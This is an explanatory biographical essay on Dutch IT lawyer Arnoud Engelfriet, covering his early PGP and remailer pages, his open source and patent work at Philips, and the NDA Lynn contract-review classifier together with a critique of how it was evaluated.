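# Arnoud Engelfriet: from patent attorney at Philips to AI lawyer at ICTRecht

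## Computer science, online privacy and the Ius Mentis website

Arnoud Engelfriet is a Dutch computer scientist, IT lawyer and European patent attorney, qualified to represent applicants before the European Patent Office. He is Chief Knowledge Officer of ICTRecht, a legal consultancy in Amsterdam, and leads its training arm. There he started a course for AI compliance officers, who check that an organisation's AI systems meet legal and ethical requirements. According to his ICTRecht staff page, *Arnoud Engelfriet*, he also lectures at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam.

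### From computer science to law

FOSSBazaar's *Arnoud Engelfriet*, a biography from about 2008 on an open source site, says that Engelfriet studied computer science in the early 1990s. While he was a student, he and his student federation ran into "some novel legal IT issues", which led him to choose IT law over a career in programming. The biography doesn't specify the issues, and neither ICTRecht nor WordCamp Nederland's *Arnoud Engelfriet*, from the organisers of a 2024 conference on the WordPress web software, repeats the story.

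Both date his involvement with the field to 1993. According to FOSSBazaar, he also began using FreeBSD, a free Unix-like operating system, as his main system that year. So 1993 is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess for the start of his studies.

The biographies don't name a university either. Engelfriet may have studied at Eindhoven University of Technology, since his e-mail address in the mid-1990s was under its domain, tue.nl.

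### The "Galactus" pages

Engelfriet ran a website from that address, under the nickname "Galactus", about staying anonymous and keeping secrets online. Its front page, *Anonymity and privacy on the Internet*, gave two reasons for hiding one's identity. A person might need protection from an oppressive government, or might want to post something personal to Usenet, the network of public discussion groups, without everyone knowing who wrote it. He divided the material into anonymity, privacy and security. The security section included programs to wipe sensitive files, choose good passwords and crack encrypted files.

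Most of the anonymity section on Ius Mentis dealt with remailers, servers that pass on e-mail while concealing who sent it. Engelfriet began the section's index page, *Anonymity*, which he last changed in June 1998, by explaining that blanking out the "Real Name" field in a newsreader is useless. Anyone can trace the message to the site it came from, and the system administrator there can look up the sender.

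A remailer breaks that trail by standing in between, and the index sorted the available servers by how well they did it:

- A pseudonymous server gives each user a substitute address and forwards any replies to the real one. The most famous, anon.penet.fi in Finland, had over 500,000 users in its database. Engelfriet rated its security as rather low, since it used no encryption and kept the database in plain text. Whoever got hold of that file would have every name.
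- A "cypherpunk" or Type I remailer strips off all the headers, the lines that record a message's origin, and sends on the rest. It keeps no return address, so nobody can reply by e-mail.
- A Mixmaster or Type II remailer requires a special program on the sender's own computer. It resists most of the attacks that can expose a Type I sender, even one who has chained a message through several remailers.

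Engelfriet noted that web forms for remailing were easy to use but sent the instructions for the remailers to the server unencrypted. He also linked to an essay defending anonymous posters against the complaint that nobody should listen to people who hide their names, and next to it he linked to an anonymous rebuttal of the essay.

The Mixmaster program contained strong encryption, and the United States restricted the export of such software under ITAR, its arms export regulations. Engelfriet therefore gave separate links on the Mixmaster page of *Anonymity*, one to an American site for American users and one to a copy in the Netherlands for everyone else. Below the links he warned that a non-US citizen who downloaded the program from a US source might be breaking the rules, at the risk of a fine of up to $1,000,000 and ten years in prison. He added that such a download also endangered the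 person who ran the American site. The advice was practical because readers who knew nothing about export law could comply with it by choosing the right link.

### The PGP FAQ

Engelfriet's other large project of these years was a list of frequently asked questions about PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), Phil Zimmermann's encryption program. He based it mostly on an earlier list by Jeff Licquia, as he explained in *About this FAQ* (1998), so it is hard to know which answers are his own. He maintained the list, posted it every month to the PGP newsgroups, and linked to a German and a Chinese version.

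PGP gives each user a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message to its owner, but only the secret key, which never leaves the owner's computer, can decrypt it. Two strangers can therefore correspond privately without first meeting to agree on a password, as older methods required. According to *The comp.security.pgp FAQ*, PGP encrypts the body of a message only once, with a random "session key", and then encrypts that short key separately for each recipient, so a message to ten people is hardly longer than a message to one.

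The program can also sign a message. It calculates a digest, a kind of fingerprint of the text, and stores it encrypted in the signature. The recipient's copy of PGP calculates the digest again, and if the two differ, the signature is bad.

Several of the questions are legal, and their answers have the same tone as the technical ones. The answer to "Is encryption legal?" is that most of the "civilized world" at least tolerates it, but that in some countries users could face a firing squad. France is listed with Iran, Russia and Iraq among the places that forbid it. The wording is unlike a lawyer's, but the answer also includes a link to a country-by-country survey of the law and an instruction to check the rules at home first.

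American rules forbade the export of PGP's source code in electronic form but allowed it in a printed book, so volunteers abroad were scanning the book to recreate the program. Canada was not subject to ITAR but honoured the American restrictions, so it was illegal to re-export a copy that had come from the United States.

Patents had changed how the software behaved. Older versions of PGP were thought to infringe an American patent on RSA, the method behind its public keys. As part of the settlement, the version from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology switched on 1 September 1994 to a slightly different message format that older versions could not read, in order to push people into upgrading. To a user this looked like a bug, and the question of why a friend with version 2.3 can't read the user's message is listed under common problems. The answer explains both the patent settlement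 and "legal_kludge", the configuration setting that restores the old format in some versions.

The FAQ also discusses whether a PGP signature binds the signer. It cites Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, the first comprehensive statute of its kind. For other places, it suggests that two parties who expect to exchange many signed agreements first agree on paper to treat digital signatures as binding. It advises readers to consult a lawyer in their own country about important contracts.

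Engelfriet also answered individual questions on www-talk, a mailing list about web technology, where he replied to someone looking for an official home of PGP ("Arnoud", 1996). He recommended the program's international homepage "or my remailers site", and asked correspondents to encrypt their mail to him if they could. He signed as Galactus, with the same key that the FAQ prints under his full name and the date 1 October 1994. If the date is right, he was using PGP at about twenty, several years before he had a job in law.

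### The law degree, and what kind of lawyer

Engelfriet also has a law degree, judging by an author note on the bookselling site AbeBooks that calls him "Mr.ir. Arnoud Engelfriet (1974)". In Dutch usage, "mr." (*meester*) marks a university degree in law and "ir." (*ingenieur*) marks an engineering degree, which fits computer science at a technical university. None of the biographies from FOSSBazaar, ICTRecht, WordCamp Nederland or AbeBooks says where or when he earned the law degree. According to FOSSBazaar, he started as a patent attorney at the electronics company Philips in 1999, "after graduation", but it doesn't specify which degree he had completed. He may have earned the law degree before then or while working at Philips.

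English-language notes call him an "IT lawyer", which in the Netherlands can mean either a *jurist* or an *advocaat*. A *jurist* is anyone with a law degree. Only those who have also taken an oath before a court and joined the register of the Netherlands Bar (NOvA) may use the title *advocaat*. Holders of the "meester" title can apply for registration, according to NOvA's page *European advocates*, but they don't have to.

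The difference matters most in court. According to *Advocaat in the Netherlands*, by the law firm Law & More, a jurist may advise, draft and negotiate, but only an advocaat may conduct a civil case for a client before a district court or on appeal. Claims up to €25,000 go to the subdistrict court, where people may appear without an advocaat. Advocaten also answer to disciplinary courts. Law & More sells the services of advocaten, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the European e-Justice Portal's *Soorten juridische beroepen* ("Types of legal professions") supports its account of supervision, stating that no central body regulates legal advisers.

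Engelfriet appears to be a jurist but not an advocaat (a member of the bar). His biographies repeatedly mention his patent attorney qualification but never bar membership. Speaking to the legal news site Advocatie, he also used the phrase "wij juristen" ("we jurists") and described the people at ICTRecht as real jurists who understand technology, though an advocaat could have said the same.

### Ius Mentis

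Engelfriet put an undated notice on the front page of the Galactus site saying that he would no longer update it and was moving everything to "my new site Ius mentis". The name is Latin for "law of the mind". The January 1997 stamp at the foot of the page is probably older than the notice. The PGP FAQ of October 1998 still listed the old addresses, which suggests that he moved the site later, but he seems never to have published a founding date.

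The new site, Ius Mentis, was about law, which had appeared on the Galactus pages only as a warning next to the software. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies (IALS) in London described the site's intended readers as lawyers and people who work in ICT, and listed patents, copyright, trademarks, database rights, information security, internet law, software and e-commerce among the topics.

Many sections opened with what Engelfriet called a crash course. According to Ius Mentis' *Intellectual property crash courses*, each one covered a single right, such as copyright or the patent, and addressed the same points: what requirements a work or invention must meet, how to obtain the right, who can hold it, what the holder can do with it, and which treaties apply. The format suits programmers with no legal training and, since the courses began with basic definitions, also lawyers who know the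 statute but need the technical terms.

By about 2008 the site held over 350 articles in Dutch and English, according to FOSSBazaar. *Ius Mentis*, a recommendation on another IT lawyer's website, Piana.eu, has the same figure in nearly the same words, so both figures probably come from Engelfriet's own count.

Engelfriet has also written a blog since 2007. ICTRecht states that he has posted every working day since then, which would come to well over four thousand posts. Some early posts mainly directed readers to the site. In *Nieuw op Iusmentis* ("New on Iusmentis"), for example, he quoted the opening of a new English article on trade secrets, linked to the rest, and promised a translation.

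WordCamp Nederland calls the site one of the most popular in the country on ICT and law, and AbeBooks says much the same of the blog. Speaker notes and book blurbs tend to be generous, and neither source gives visitor numbers. ICTRecht's *Koen Bulthuis*, a profile of one of the firm's legal counsels, provides smaller but more concrete evidence, reporting that Bulthuis joined in 2022 after reading an Ius Mentis post about illegal downloading.

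### A worked example: who owns a game credit?

One post from about September 2007 illustrates Engelfriet's method well. It appears on an archive page that opens with Ius Mentis' *Alweer eerste rechtszaak over GPL* ("Yet another first lawsuit over the GPL"). In the news that week was a school pupil who was beaten up over credits in the online game RuneScape. A columnist had written that this was no different in principle from stealing someone's marbles. Engelfriet observed that assault is a crime whatever the motive, but he was interested in whether it is illegal to trick someone out of game credits.

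He began with the rules of the game. A player who spends weeks earning an expensive suit of armour and loses it when another player kills the character has no grounds for complaint, because the game allows it. If the other player used a bot, a program that plays automatically, that is cheating, and the victim should go to the people who run the game. A court can sometimes award damages for breaking the rules of play, as when a vicious tackle breaks a footballer's leg.

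Players were buying and selling game objects for real money on trading sites, and people who have paid for something start to talk about property and theft. Engelfriet applied the Dutch Civil Code, under which a person can own only objects that humans can control, not abstract things. Copyright can cover a text and a patent can cover an invention, but a patent holder does not own the invention and can only forbid others to exploit it commercially.

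Engelfriet then turned to an argument that a technical reader would want to make. A game object consists of electric currents or magnetic fields in a computer, and because these are physical, unique and under human control, it could be called a thing. He took the argument seriously but reported that the drafters of the legal code, whom he called "alfa's" (roughly, arts graduates), had rejected it. In their view, the legal concept of a thing differs from the physicist's concept of matter and depends only on the needs of legal practice.

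From this he concluded that if enough people believe they own their virtual furniture, then they do. That goes further than the passage he quoted. The needs of legal practice depend on more than how many people hold a belief, and a judge might weigh other things, such as the game company's terms. Still, his conclusion works as a way to explain to programmers that the test is social rather than physical.

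He closed with copyright, where the answer is clearer. Someone who designs an object for the virtual world Second Life probably holds copyright in it, just as with a drawing on paper. Standard game objects are made by the game's designers, so a player who only uses them or passes them on has no copyright in them.

In another post from the same weeks, Engelfriet corrected a magazine writer who had told entrepreneurs that a patent secures their right to produce. He replied that a patent is only "a permit to litigate". Someone who invents a better way to make a medicine can patent the method and still need permission from whoever holds the patent on the medicine itself. He signed the post "Arnoud (octrooigemachtigde)", Dutch for patent attorney.

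## Patents and open source software at Philips

Engelfriet worked for Philips from 1999 to 2008 as a patent attorney and IP counsel, an in-house adviser on intellectual property such as patents, copyright and licences. WordCamp Nederland says he worked there for nine years and ICTRecht says ten, perhaps because ICTRecht counts both the first and last calendar years.

### Qualifying as a patent attorney

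A patent attorney turns an engineer's invention into a patent application. The most important part is the claims, which define what competitors may not do without permission. The patent office refuses claims so broad that they cover things that already exist, but competitors can easily design around claims that are too narrow. The attorney argues the case with the office's examiner, and after the grant may have to defend the patent against challengers or advise on whether another product infringes it.

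At a large company, the attorney does this for one employer and often also helps with its deals. P.E. de Haan, another Philips IP counsel, helped set up research collaborations with companies and universities, according to the author note in *Octrooien aan het werk* ("Patents at work").

Dutch law protects the title of patent attorney. Candidates need a master's degree in a technical or scientific subject and then work for three years as trainees under an experienced attorney, according to *How do I become a patent attorney?* by the Orde van Octrooigemachtigden, the profession's Dutch institute. They also take six exams, according to the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Patents Conditions for Registration*. Three test theory, and the other three require candidates to draft two patent applications and write a piece of advice. Those who pass can take an oath and join the register. A law degree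 isn't required, so a computer scientist could start the traineeship straight away.

The European title has a separate exam but similar conditions. *Qualifying as a European Patent Attorney*, published by epi, the institute of European patent attorneys, lists a technical degree and at least three years of professional practice. The 1994 exam rules, which applied when Engelfriet trained, also required a technical degree and three years of full-time training, according to the EPO's *European qualifying examination*. A Dutch traineeship counts towards both titles, and most Dutch patent attorneys hold both.

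Engelfriet joined the Dutch register of patent attorneys on 17 October 2002 as number 803, according to Octrooicentrum Nederland's *Octrooigemachtigdenregister per 7 januari 2026* (2026). He had started at Philips three years earlier, so he probably began as a trainee, although FOSSBazaar describes him as a patent attorney from 1999. His biographies don't give the date he passed the European exam. De Haan registered as a Dutch patent attorney in 2004 and as a European one in 2005.

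The register lists him as "Ir. A.P. Engelfriet", with only the engineering title, while several others have "Mr. Ir." This may mean that he earned his law degree after 2002, or that nobody updated the entry. He is not the Adrianus R. C. Engelfriet named as an inventor on Philips patents from 1983 onwards, since Arnoud Engelfriet was only about nine that year.

### Contracts, licences and the "Lainux" question

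WordCamp Nederland lists Engelfriet's fields of work as software, ICT contracts, joint development agreements, and patent and technology licences. In a joint development agreement, two companies working on a product together settle who does what and who owns the resulting inventions and code. A patent licence gives another company permission to use an invention, usually for a fee. A technology licence also includes technical support. Engelfriet told Woolls-King and Keeping (2005), who were writing in Philips's research magazine, that the company was moving towards technology licensing.

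Companies negotiate and sign such agreements, whereas open source licence terms come with software that any programmer can download. By 2002, people at Philips had evidently noticed this. According to FOSSBazaar, Engelfriet's boss asked him what this "Lainux" thing was. Engelfriet replied that it was pronounced "Li-nux", and his boss appointed him the expert on everything free and open.

He then set up the company's open source policy and ran its licensing team, which reviewed over 3,000 software packages. If that took about six years, the team averaged roughly two packages per working day, so many of the reviews must have been fairly routine. FOSSBazaar doesn't describe the policy, but Ius mentis' *Mixed-source software development*, which he published in Intellectual Asset Magazine in 2006, is the best guide to his thinking. He wrote that many companies treated open source as "not allowed,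 unless", and argued that a policy should instead specify where and how to use it.

His main reason was that a ban was impractical. By his figures, the GNU General Public License (GPL) covered about 65% of all open source software and a milder variant, the Lesser GPL, another 20%. A company that refused both would lose virtually all the key components for devices with built-in software. He sorted the more than 40 open source licences into three groups:

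- Free-for-all licences, such as BSD and MIT, only require credit to the original authors.
- Keep-open licences, such as the Lesser GPL, require a company to share its changes to the component, but it can keep the larger product closed.
- Share-alike licences, such as the GPL, require a company that modifies or extends the software to release the whole result as open source.

Linux Today's *FOSS license compliance in the consumer electronics market* describes an early lack of case law and lists the Debian Legal mailing list as one of the few resources at the time. Engelfriet was a regular there, according to FOSSBazaar, and he also published the first Dutch-language legal review of GPL version 3.

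### What a review checks

Suppose a company makes a portable music player whose selling point is software that picks songs to suit the listener. An engineer wants to add a GPL component that decodes an audio format. A reviewer has to work through several questions:

1. Will the software leave the company? The duty to share source code applies only when the company passes the software on to others. An internal test tool would raise no problem, but this component will be inside every player sold.
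2. Has the engineer changed the component? If so, the company must release the changed version.
3. How does the component connect to the rest of the software? If the engineer builds it into the same program as the song picker, the GPL applies to the combined program and the company has to publish the song picker too. If the decoder runs as a separate program and only exchanges data with the song picker, the company can normally keep the song picker closed.
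4. Does the company hold patents on what the component does? By distributing it, the company may have to give others a free licence to those patents, which matters a great deal to a firm that earns royalties.

The third question is the hardest, because programmers can combine software in many ways and the boundary between one program and two isn't always clear. If the answer is unfavourable, the company can separate the two parts, buy a different decoder or publish everything.

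Once the company knows what it must release, it has to make the source code available to customers. The usual method under version 2 of the GPL is a written offer, valid for at least three years. Philips (2023) includes one in a product document for packages whose licences require it. Customers can write to an "Open Source Team" at Philips Intellectual Property & Standards, the department where Engelfriet had worked.

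He had argued for separating the parts in *mysql* (2003), a thread on a mailing list about open source licences. He wrote that it was wrong to call the GPL "viral" and avoid it in business, since "You just have to make the right architectural decisions." Mitchell Baker of Mozilla objected that this was sometimes almost impossible once the code existed, and that "adding another lawyer" made a complex project more likely to fail. Engelfriet conceded that it wasn't easy, and asked whether Baker had meant "layer". In the 2006 article he recommended involving the lawyers at the start of the design, which addresses at least part of Baker's objection.

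### Open source for commodity features

His best-known advice from this period, given in the same article, is to use open source mainly for a product's commodity features, the parts it needs but customers don't care about, such as the operating system inside a television. A company gains no advantage over its competitors by writing these parts itself, so it may as well save the money and share the maintenance with others.

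Differentiators are the features that persuade people to buy one product rather than another. Engelfriet advised companies to develop these themselves, since publishing the code would let every competitor offer the same features, and buying them would make the company dependent on a supplier. Baseline features fall in between. His example was MP3 support, which buyers required in a music player but didn't treat as a reason to choose one. He suggested using open source for baseline features unless the company was licensing them to others for money.

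He also borrowed the economic rule that a company should make the complement of its product a commodity. If music becomes easier to buy online, people want more music players. Similarly, a television that can summarise programmes automatically is useful only if it can decode digital video, so its maker benefits when decoding becomes cheap and standard.

An exception arises when a commodity component is so closely tied to a differentiator that a share-alike licence would force the company to publish both. Engelfriet's example was ABISS, a Philips addition to Linux that lets a program read video from a hard disk at a guaranteed speed. Philips wanted the Linux community to adopt and help maintain it. But the company had put a lot of research into the algorithms that schedule the disk's work, and building them directly into Linux would have placed them under the GPL.

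The engineers and the IP department therefore split ABISS. Philips released the general framework as a change to Linux under the GPL, and moved the scheduling algorithm and its settings into separate components that could stay closed. The release included a basic scheduler so it would work, but left out Philips's best know-how. The plan depended on the GPL not extending to a closed module loaded into Linux. Some Linux developers believe the GPL does extend to such modules, an objection Engelfriet didn't discuss.

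The database company MySQL interviewed Engelfriet for its magazine in March 2008 and asked him to expand on this advice, as he reported in *Interview with Arnoud Engelfriet, IP counsel at Philips*.

### The software patent directive

Engelfriet was also involved in a much more public argument over whether Europe should allow patents on software. The European Patent Convention excludes computer programs "as such". In his chapter of *To patent or …* (Raven, Engelfriet and colleagues, about 2010), he explained how the European Patent Office gradually narrowed that exclusion. From the mid-1980s it accepted inventions that used software if they had a technical effect, as in a mobile phone. In 1998 its boards of appeal allowed patents on the software itself if it produced a technical result.

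National practice varied, and in 2002 the European Commission proposed a directive to harmonise it, largely following the patent office's approach. Open source developers and many small firms objected. Copyright protects only the code someone has written, so a programmer can legally write a rival to an existing program, but a patent covers the underlying method, and a programmer can infringe it without knowing it exists.

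On 24 September 2003 the European Parliament rewrote the proposal to exclude anything that consisted of data processing. The heads of Philips, Nokia, Ericsson, Siemens and Alcatel protested in a joint letter, reported in The Irish Times' *R&D spend may be wasted if patent proposals go ahead*, that this would remove protection from much of their research and put €15 billion of spending a year at risk. The member states' ministers then reversed most of Parliament's changes and sent the text back.

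The European Parliament rejected the software patents proposal on 6 July 2005 by 648 votes to 14, with 18 abstentions. According to the Parliament's *Patent law* (2005), Michel Rocard, the member responsible for the file, said that Parliament was evenly split and that all the political groups preferred no law to the risk of one they couldn't accept. eWeek's *EU Rejects Controversial Software Patents Proposal* (2005) reported that the Commission stood by its promise not to propose another. Existing practice therefore continued, and both sides claimed victory.

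According to the author note in *To patent or …*, Engelfriet was involved in the debate in 2005, while at Philips, but the note doesn't describe his role. Publicly, he defended the company's position. He told Woolls-King and Keeping that he was pleased with the vote, and that the directive would have wiped out about two-thirds of the patents in Europe's high-technology industry. That description fits Parliament's 2003 version better than the text it rejected in 2005, which would have allowed such patents. His relief makes more sense if he feared that Parliament would restore its earlier changes.

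He wrote more critically about patents after leaving Philips. In *To patent or …* he presented the two-thirds figure as something patent holders had feared. He also wrote that most software patents that followed the 1998 decisions turned out to be hardly new, and called patents a serious threat to open source. His new job may partly explain the change, but he had already admitted in 2005 that small companies struggled to find out what patents covered.

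### The Open Invention Network

Four months after the vote, Philips helped found an organisation that protects Linux from patents. Open Invention Network (2005) announced its launch on 10 November, with money from IBM, Novell, Philips, Red Hat and Sony. It buys patents and licenses them for free to anyone who agrees not to enforce their own patents against Linux. If another company sues a member over Linux, the network can give that member patents to countersue with.

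This fits Engelfriet's commodity argument. Philips could keep its patents on the features that sold its products while avoiding patent disputes over an operating system it shared with competitors.

However, there is no evidence that the network was Engelfriet's idea. In *Amid the patent wars, an oasis of calm collaboration*, Parloff (2015) traces the idea to Dave Kappos and other IBM staff, who sketched the plan in the summer of 2004 and refined it with representatives of the other four companies. Parloff doesn't name the representatives from Philips, and Ruud Peters, the head of the company's intellectual property department, gave its statement at the launch. FOSSBazaar says only that Philips founded the network, and joined the CE Linux Forum, an industry group for Linux in consumer electronics, during Engelfriet's "reign". As the company's open source specialist, he may well have advised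 on both.

The network grew from 32 licensees in February 2008 to more than 4,100 members, according to Open Invention Network (2026). Its effect is harder to measure, because nobody can count the lawsuits it may have prevented. Florian Mueller, a patent analyst whose past clients include Microsoft, told Parloff that it was "more of a myth and a mystery", pointing out that members such as HTC and LG still paid Microsoft for patent licences on their Android phones. Keith Bergelt, the network's chief executive, replied that nobody had sued over the Linux part of Android, only over software that runs on top of it.

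## ICTRecht and the contract-reading system NDA Lynn

Engelfriet left Philips in 2008 for ICTRecht, which Steven Ras had founded in 2004. Ras first advised hosting providers and web shops, and drafted general terms and service level agreements, which specify how reliable a service must be. He told Advocatie that traditional law firms then had few people who knew both law and ICT. Twenty years later, ICTRecht had almost 150 lawyers.

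The same article names Engelfriet as one of the firm's two figureheads from 2004, when he still worked at Philips. He may have helped the firm from outside, or the article may treat its early years as a single period.

Engelfriet headed ICTRecht by 2021, according to Advocatie. The firm's magazine, ICTRecht (2023), lists him as general director and training director. By February 2025 Ras was chief executive and Engelfriet was Chief Knowledge Officer, so judging by his title, he had moved from running the firm towards teaching.

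### JuriBlox

Engelfriet also wrote software at ICTRecht. One of his programs assembled a standard contract from the user's answers to a questionnaire about the parties and the purpose. In 2015 he and Ras moved the program into a separate company, JuriBlox.

He told Advocatie that customers could not load their own contracts at first, so the developers made this possible. An employer could then tick a job title, and the passage about a lease car would automatically appear in the employment contract. Later versions also let colleagues check, amend and track documents together.

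None of this requires machine learning, because a lawyer writes the paragraphs in advance, along with rules for when to include each one. But an NDA (non-disclosure agreement, a contract to keep exchanged information confidential) often comes from another company, in that company's own words, and such rules are little help in reading it.

### How NDA Lynn reads a contract

Companies sign NDAs before they show each other prototypes, customer lists or business plans. Engelfriet explained in *Getting the NDA out of the Way with Machine Learning*, a 2018 post on the blog of the machine learning company BigML, that each NDA is different, although businesspeople tend to regard them as standard documents. A lawyer reviewing one mostly looks for departures from the usual text, which is dull work that costs the client a lot.

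Engelfriet wanted to automate the first check of non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). In The Next Web's *This AI checks NDAs for free* (2018), he said that a businessman who can't afford to have every NDA checked "only needs to know which one" deserves a professional's attention. He and Ras launched NDA Lynn as a free website in 2017, and Engelfriet described its development that year in the paper *Creating an Artificial Intelligence for NDA Evaluation*.

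The system relies on classifiers, machine learning models that assign each input to one of several categories. It works in four steps:

1. The software extracts the text and splits it into sentences. Clauses and headings would be more natural units for a lawyer, but a computer has trouble recognising them.
2. A topic model assigns each sentence to one of twenty-odd legal categories, such as the purpose of the NDA, the duration of confidentiality or security. The software treats all the sentences in one category as a single clause.
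3. A separate clause model for each category rates what Engelfriet calls the clause's "flavor". A security clause, for instance, may be strict, intermediate or relaxed.
4. A lookup table turns the rating into advice. For this it needs the answer to the only question the user gets: are you giving information, receiving it, or both?

Suppose an NDA's only sentence on security requires the recipient to protect the information as carefully as its own. The topic model should classify this sentence as security, and the security model might well rate it as relaxed, because it lets a company that is careless with its own information be equally careless with the information it receives.

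A relaxed clause is bad for an inventor using the system to check an agreement that covers drawings of a prototype. The recipient could keep the drawings on a poorly protected server where a competitor finds them, and still not have broken the clause. A manufacturer receiving the drawings would welcome the same clause with the same rating, because the company can keep its existing practices.

A strict clause reverses the advice. If the manufacturer must encrypt every drawing and record who opens it, the inventor is well protected, but the manufacturer has extra work and can breach the contract with a single mistake. Companies that both give and receive information have reasons to dislike either extreme.

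The models therefore only describe the text, and the table sets out what counts as good or bad. This made it easy to sell a Business Edition, which let a company edit the table to match its own policy. For example, a firm that didn't mind NDAs with no end date could let them pass. By Engelfriet's account, the company changed only the table and still relied on his models to recognise and rate clauses, though The Next Web described this as training the AI in the company's own biases.

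### Training the models

Engelfriet collected 375 documents for the first version and kept 304. They contained about 10,000 sentences, according to The Next Web, and he labelled them by hand. He then trained the models with BigML's online service and called the training "a short point-and-click exercise".

Engelfriet told The Next Web that "AI has become a commodity." At Philips he had advised companies to share the commodity parts of a product and develop the distinctive parts themselves. Lynn fits that advice, since he rented the machine learning and supplied the labelled contracts and the legal judgement himself.

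The paper compares several types of model by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with recall. If an NDA has ten sentences about security and a model flags eight sentences as security, six of them correctly, its precision is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, its recall is 6 out of 10, or 0.6, and its F1 is about 0.67.

Boosted trees scored 0.64, against 0.44 and 0.45 for the alternatives. A decision tree sorts a sentence by a series of simple tests, such as whether it contains the word "years". Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Engelfriet then added 1,517 sentences made up for training, and the score rose to 0.68. That is far better than guessing among twenty categories, but a model with that score still makes many mistakes.

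The later figures are much higher, though they don't all measure the same thing:

| Version | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, boosted trees | F1 of 0.64 | Sorting sentences by topic |
| 2017, with synthetic sentences | F1 of 0.68 | Sorting sentences by topic |
| 2017, final | 87% accuracy | Correct recommendations, according to the paper's abstract |
| 2018, over 1,200 NDAs | 94% accuracy | Sorting sentences by topic |
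| 2018, over 1,200 NDAs | "well over 90%" on average | Rating clauses |

Even the meaning of the 87% is uncertain. Artificial Lawyer's *Dutch AI Start-Up, NDA Lynn, Seeks To Crack Everyday Doc Review* describes it as the share of clauses the system identifies correctly, which isn't the same as the share of correct recommendations. The article also gives a precision of 88.24% and a recall of 82.85%, which give an F1 of roughly 0.85.

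The table's 87% and 94% can't be compared directly, because a recommendation depends on both the topic and the rating. If the topic were right 94% of the time and the rating 93%, and the errors were unrelated, both would be right about 87% of the time. The figures therefore don't show whether the 2018 system had better parts than the 2017 system or much the same ones. More data probably did help, since Engelfriet had about four times as many NDAs by 2018.

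The NDAs in the collection had 30 to 60 sentences each, so at 94% accuracy the topic model would put about two to four sentences of a typical NDA in the wrong category. Some of these errors are harmless, because the rest of the clause may still produce the right rating.

### Problems with the evidence

All of these scores come from Engelfriet, who built the system and sold services around it. That is normal for a small project, and he was unusually open in publishing a paper. But the test has weaknesses that the percentages don't show.

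Engelfriet did all the labelling. It is usually clear whether a sentence is about security, but lawyers might disagree about whether a clause is strict or intermediate. The scores therefore measure how often Lynn's output matched his labels. He acknowledged to The Next Web that Lynn had picked up his biases against certain clauses.

A more serious problem is that about 30% of the evaluation data was relabelled after the model's output was known. This can be reasonable, because someone who labels thousands of sentences will make mistakes, and checking where the labels and the model's output differ is an efficient way to find them. But a person who has seen the model's answer may be inclined to accept it, and rechecking only the differences misses cases where the label and the model are both wrong. Both effects raise the score. A much better test would have been to have a second lawyer label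 a fresh set of NDAs without seeing the output.

The paper is also inconsistent about its method. The abstract mentions a "support vector machine", a technique for finding the best boundary between categories, whereas the main text describes boosted trees. The mention in the abstract may be left over from an earlier draft, but anyone who wanted to repeat the work would have to guess which model produced the final result.

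When a tool decides which contracts a lawyer sees, a false approval is worse than a false alarm because probably nobody will read the contract again. A false alarm took some of the user's time, or cost €99 if the user accepted the site's offer of a review by Engelfriet himself. Engelfriet told Artificial Lawyer that Lynn had never yet approved a clearly unusual clause. If true, this would matter more than any of the percentages, but it is hard to see how he could know. Users whose NDAs passed had little reason to come back, and overall accuracy doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

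### The California error

Engelfriet told The Next Web that he had found one systematic error. Lynn consistently rated NDAs under Californian law as too strict, even when their terms were quite permissive. A disproportionate number of the Californian NDAs in his original collection happened to be strict, so the model had learned to associate the state with that rating.

The training process could not have prevented this, because a classifier uses whatever separates the categories in its examples, and in these examples "California" was a good clue. A lawyer knows that the choice of law doesn't make a security clause strict, but nobody had given the model that knowledge, and it could have learned it only from enough lenient Californian contracts.

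An ordinary accuracy test might have missed the error too. If the test documents came from the same collection, most of the Californian ones would also be strict, so the shortcut would usually produce the right answer. The error shows up only when someone who understands the contracts notices that a lenient one has received a bad rating. Engelfriet could notice this because he was both the developer and the lawyer.

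### The comparison with human lawyers

The Next Web reported an accuracy of 94.8% for Lynn and compared it with the 85% that human lawyers had averaged in a new study by LawGeex, a competitor. Lynn wasn't tested in that study, so the comparison doesn't show that it was better than a lawyer.

LawGeex had asked 20 experienced US lawyers to review five NDAs, as reported in Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers*. They had four hours to mark where each of 30 listed issues occurred, according to the Law Gazette. The organisers compared the results with model answers from senior academics. LawGeex's software averaged 94%, but the two best lawyers each scored 95%.

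Finding 30 kinds of legal issue in unfamiliar contracts is a different task from sorting sentences into twenty-odd topics, and the answer key came from different people. The LawGeex software was also trained on tens of thousands of contracts, according to Superlegal, a brand of the same company, while Lynn was trained on about 1,200. It is therefore unclear how well Lynn would have done on the five NDAs.

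The study does provide some indirect evidence about Lynn. One lawyer found 55% of the relevant issues in one of the NDAs, and another found 58%. If experienced lawyers miss that many issues when they work from a fixed list, any single lawyer's labels are an unreliable standard.

Prism Legal, a blog on the business of law, attributed the lawyers' errors to the variety of NDAs and asked whether simpler, more standardised agreements would serve everyone better. Engelfriet also raised the idea of standardisation, recommending careful review only "until the legal world comes up with a standard NDA". Such a standard would remove most of the need for Lynn.

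### From NDAs to other contracts

About 2,000 people had used Lynn by the time Artificial Lawyer wrote about it. It was free for users who let the system learn from their documents and cost €45 for those who didn't. According to Engelfriet, 90% chose the free option.

In May 2021 Lynn Legal, a subsidiary of JuriBlox, launched DPA Lynn to review data processing agreements. European privacy law requires these contracts when one company handles personal data for another. Engelfriet and Jeroen Zweers, a specialist in legal innovation, had trained the system. Unlike NDA Lynn, it could correct a contract as well as comment on it. Advocatie reported an accuracy of 0.91 and a review time of 80 seconds.

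Engelfriet added that customers accepted over 80% of the documents with at most a minimal change. This figure is more useful than the accuracy because it depends on the customers' judgement rather than the developers' labels. It would be more convincing with evidence that customers read the documents closely before accepting them.

The next version, for the Dutch legal expenses insurer DAS, checked settlement agreements, which set out the terms on which an employee leaves an employer. Engelfriet wrote in ICTRecht's magazine that the checker took a minute, compared with about an hour for a lawyer's standard check. Ras told Advocatie that it did "95 percent" of the work, though a lawyer still had to go through the agreement afterwards. For law firms, he spoke of half an hour instead of a few hours, a saving well below 95 percent. DAS confirms that the checker went live in late 2022 and supported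 its lawyers in employment cases.

### After ChatGPT

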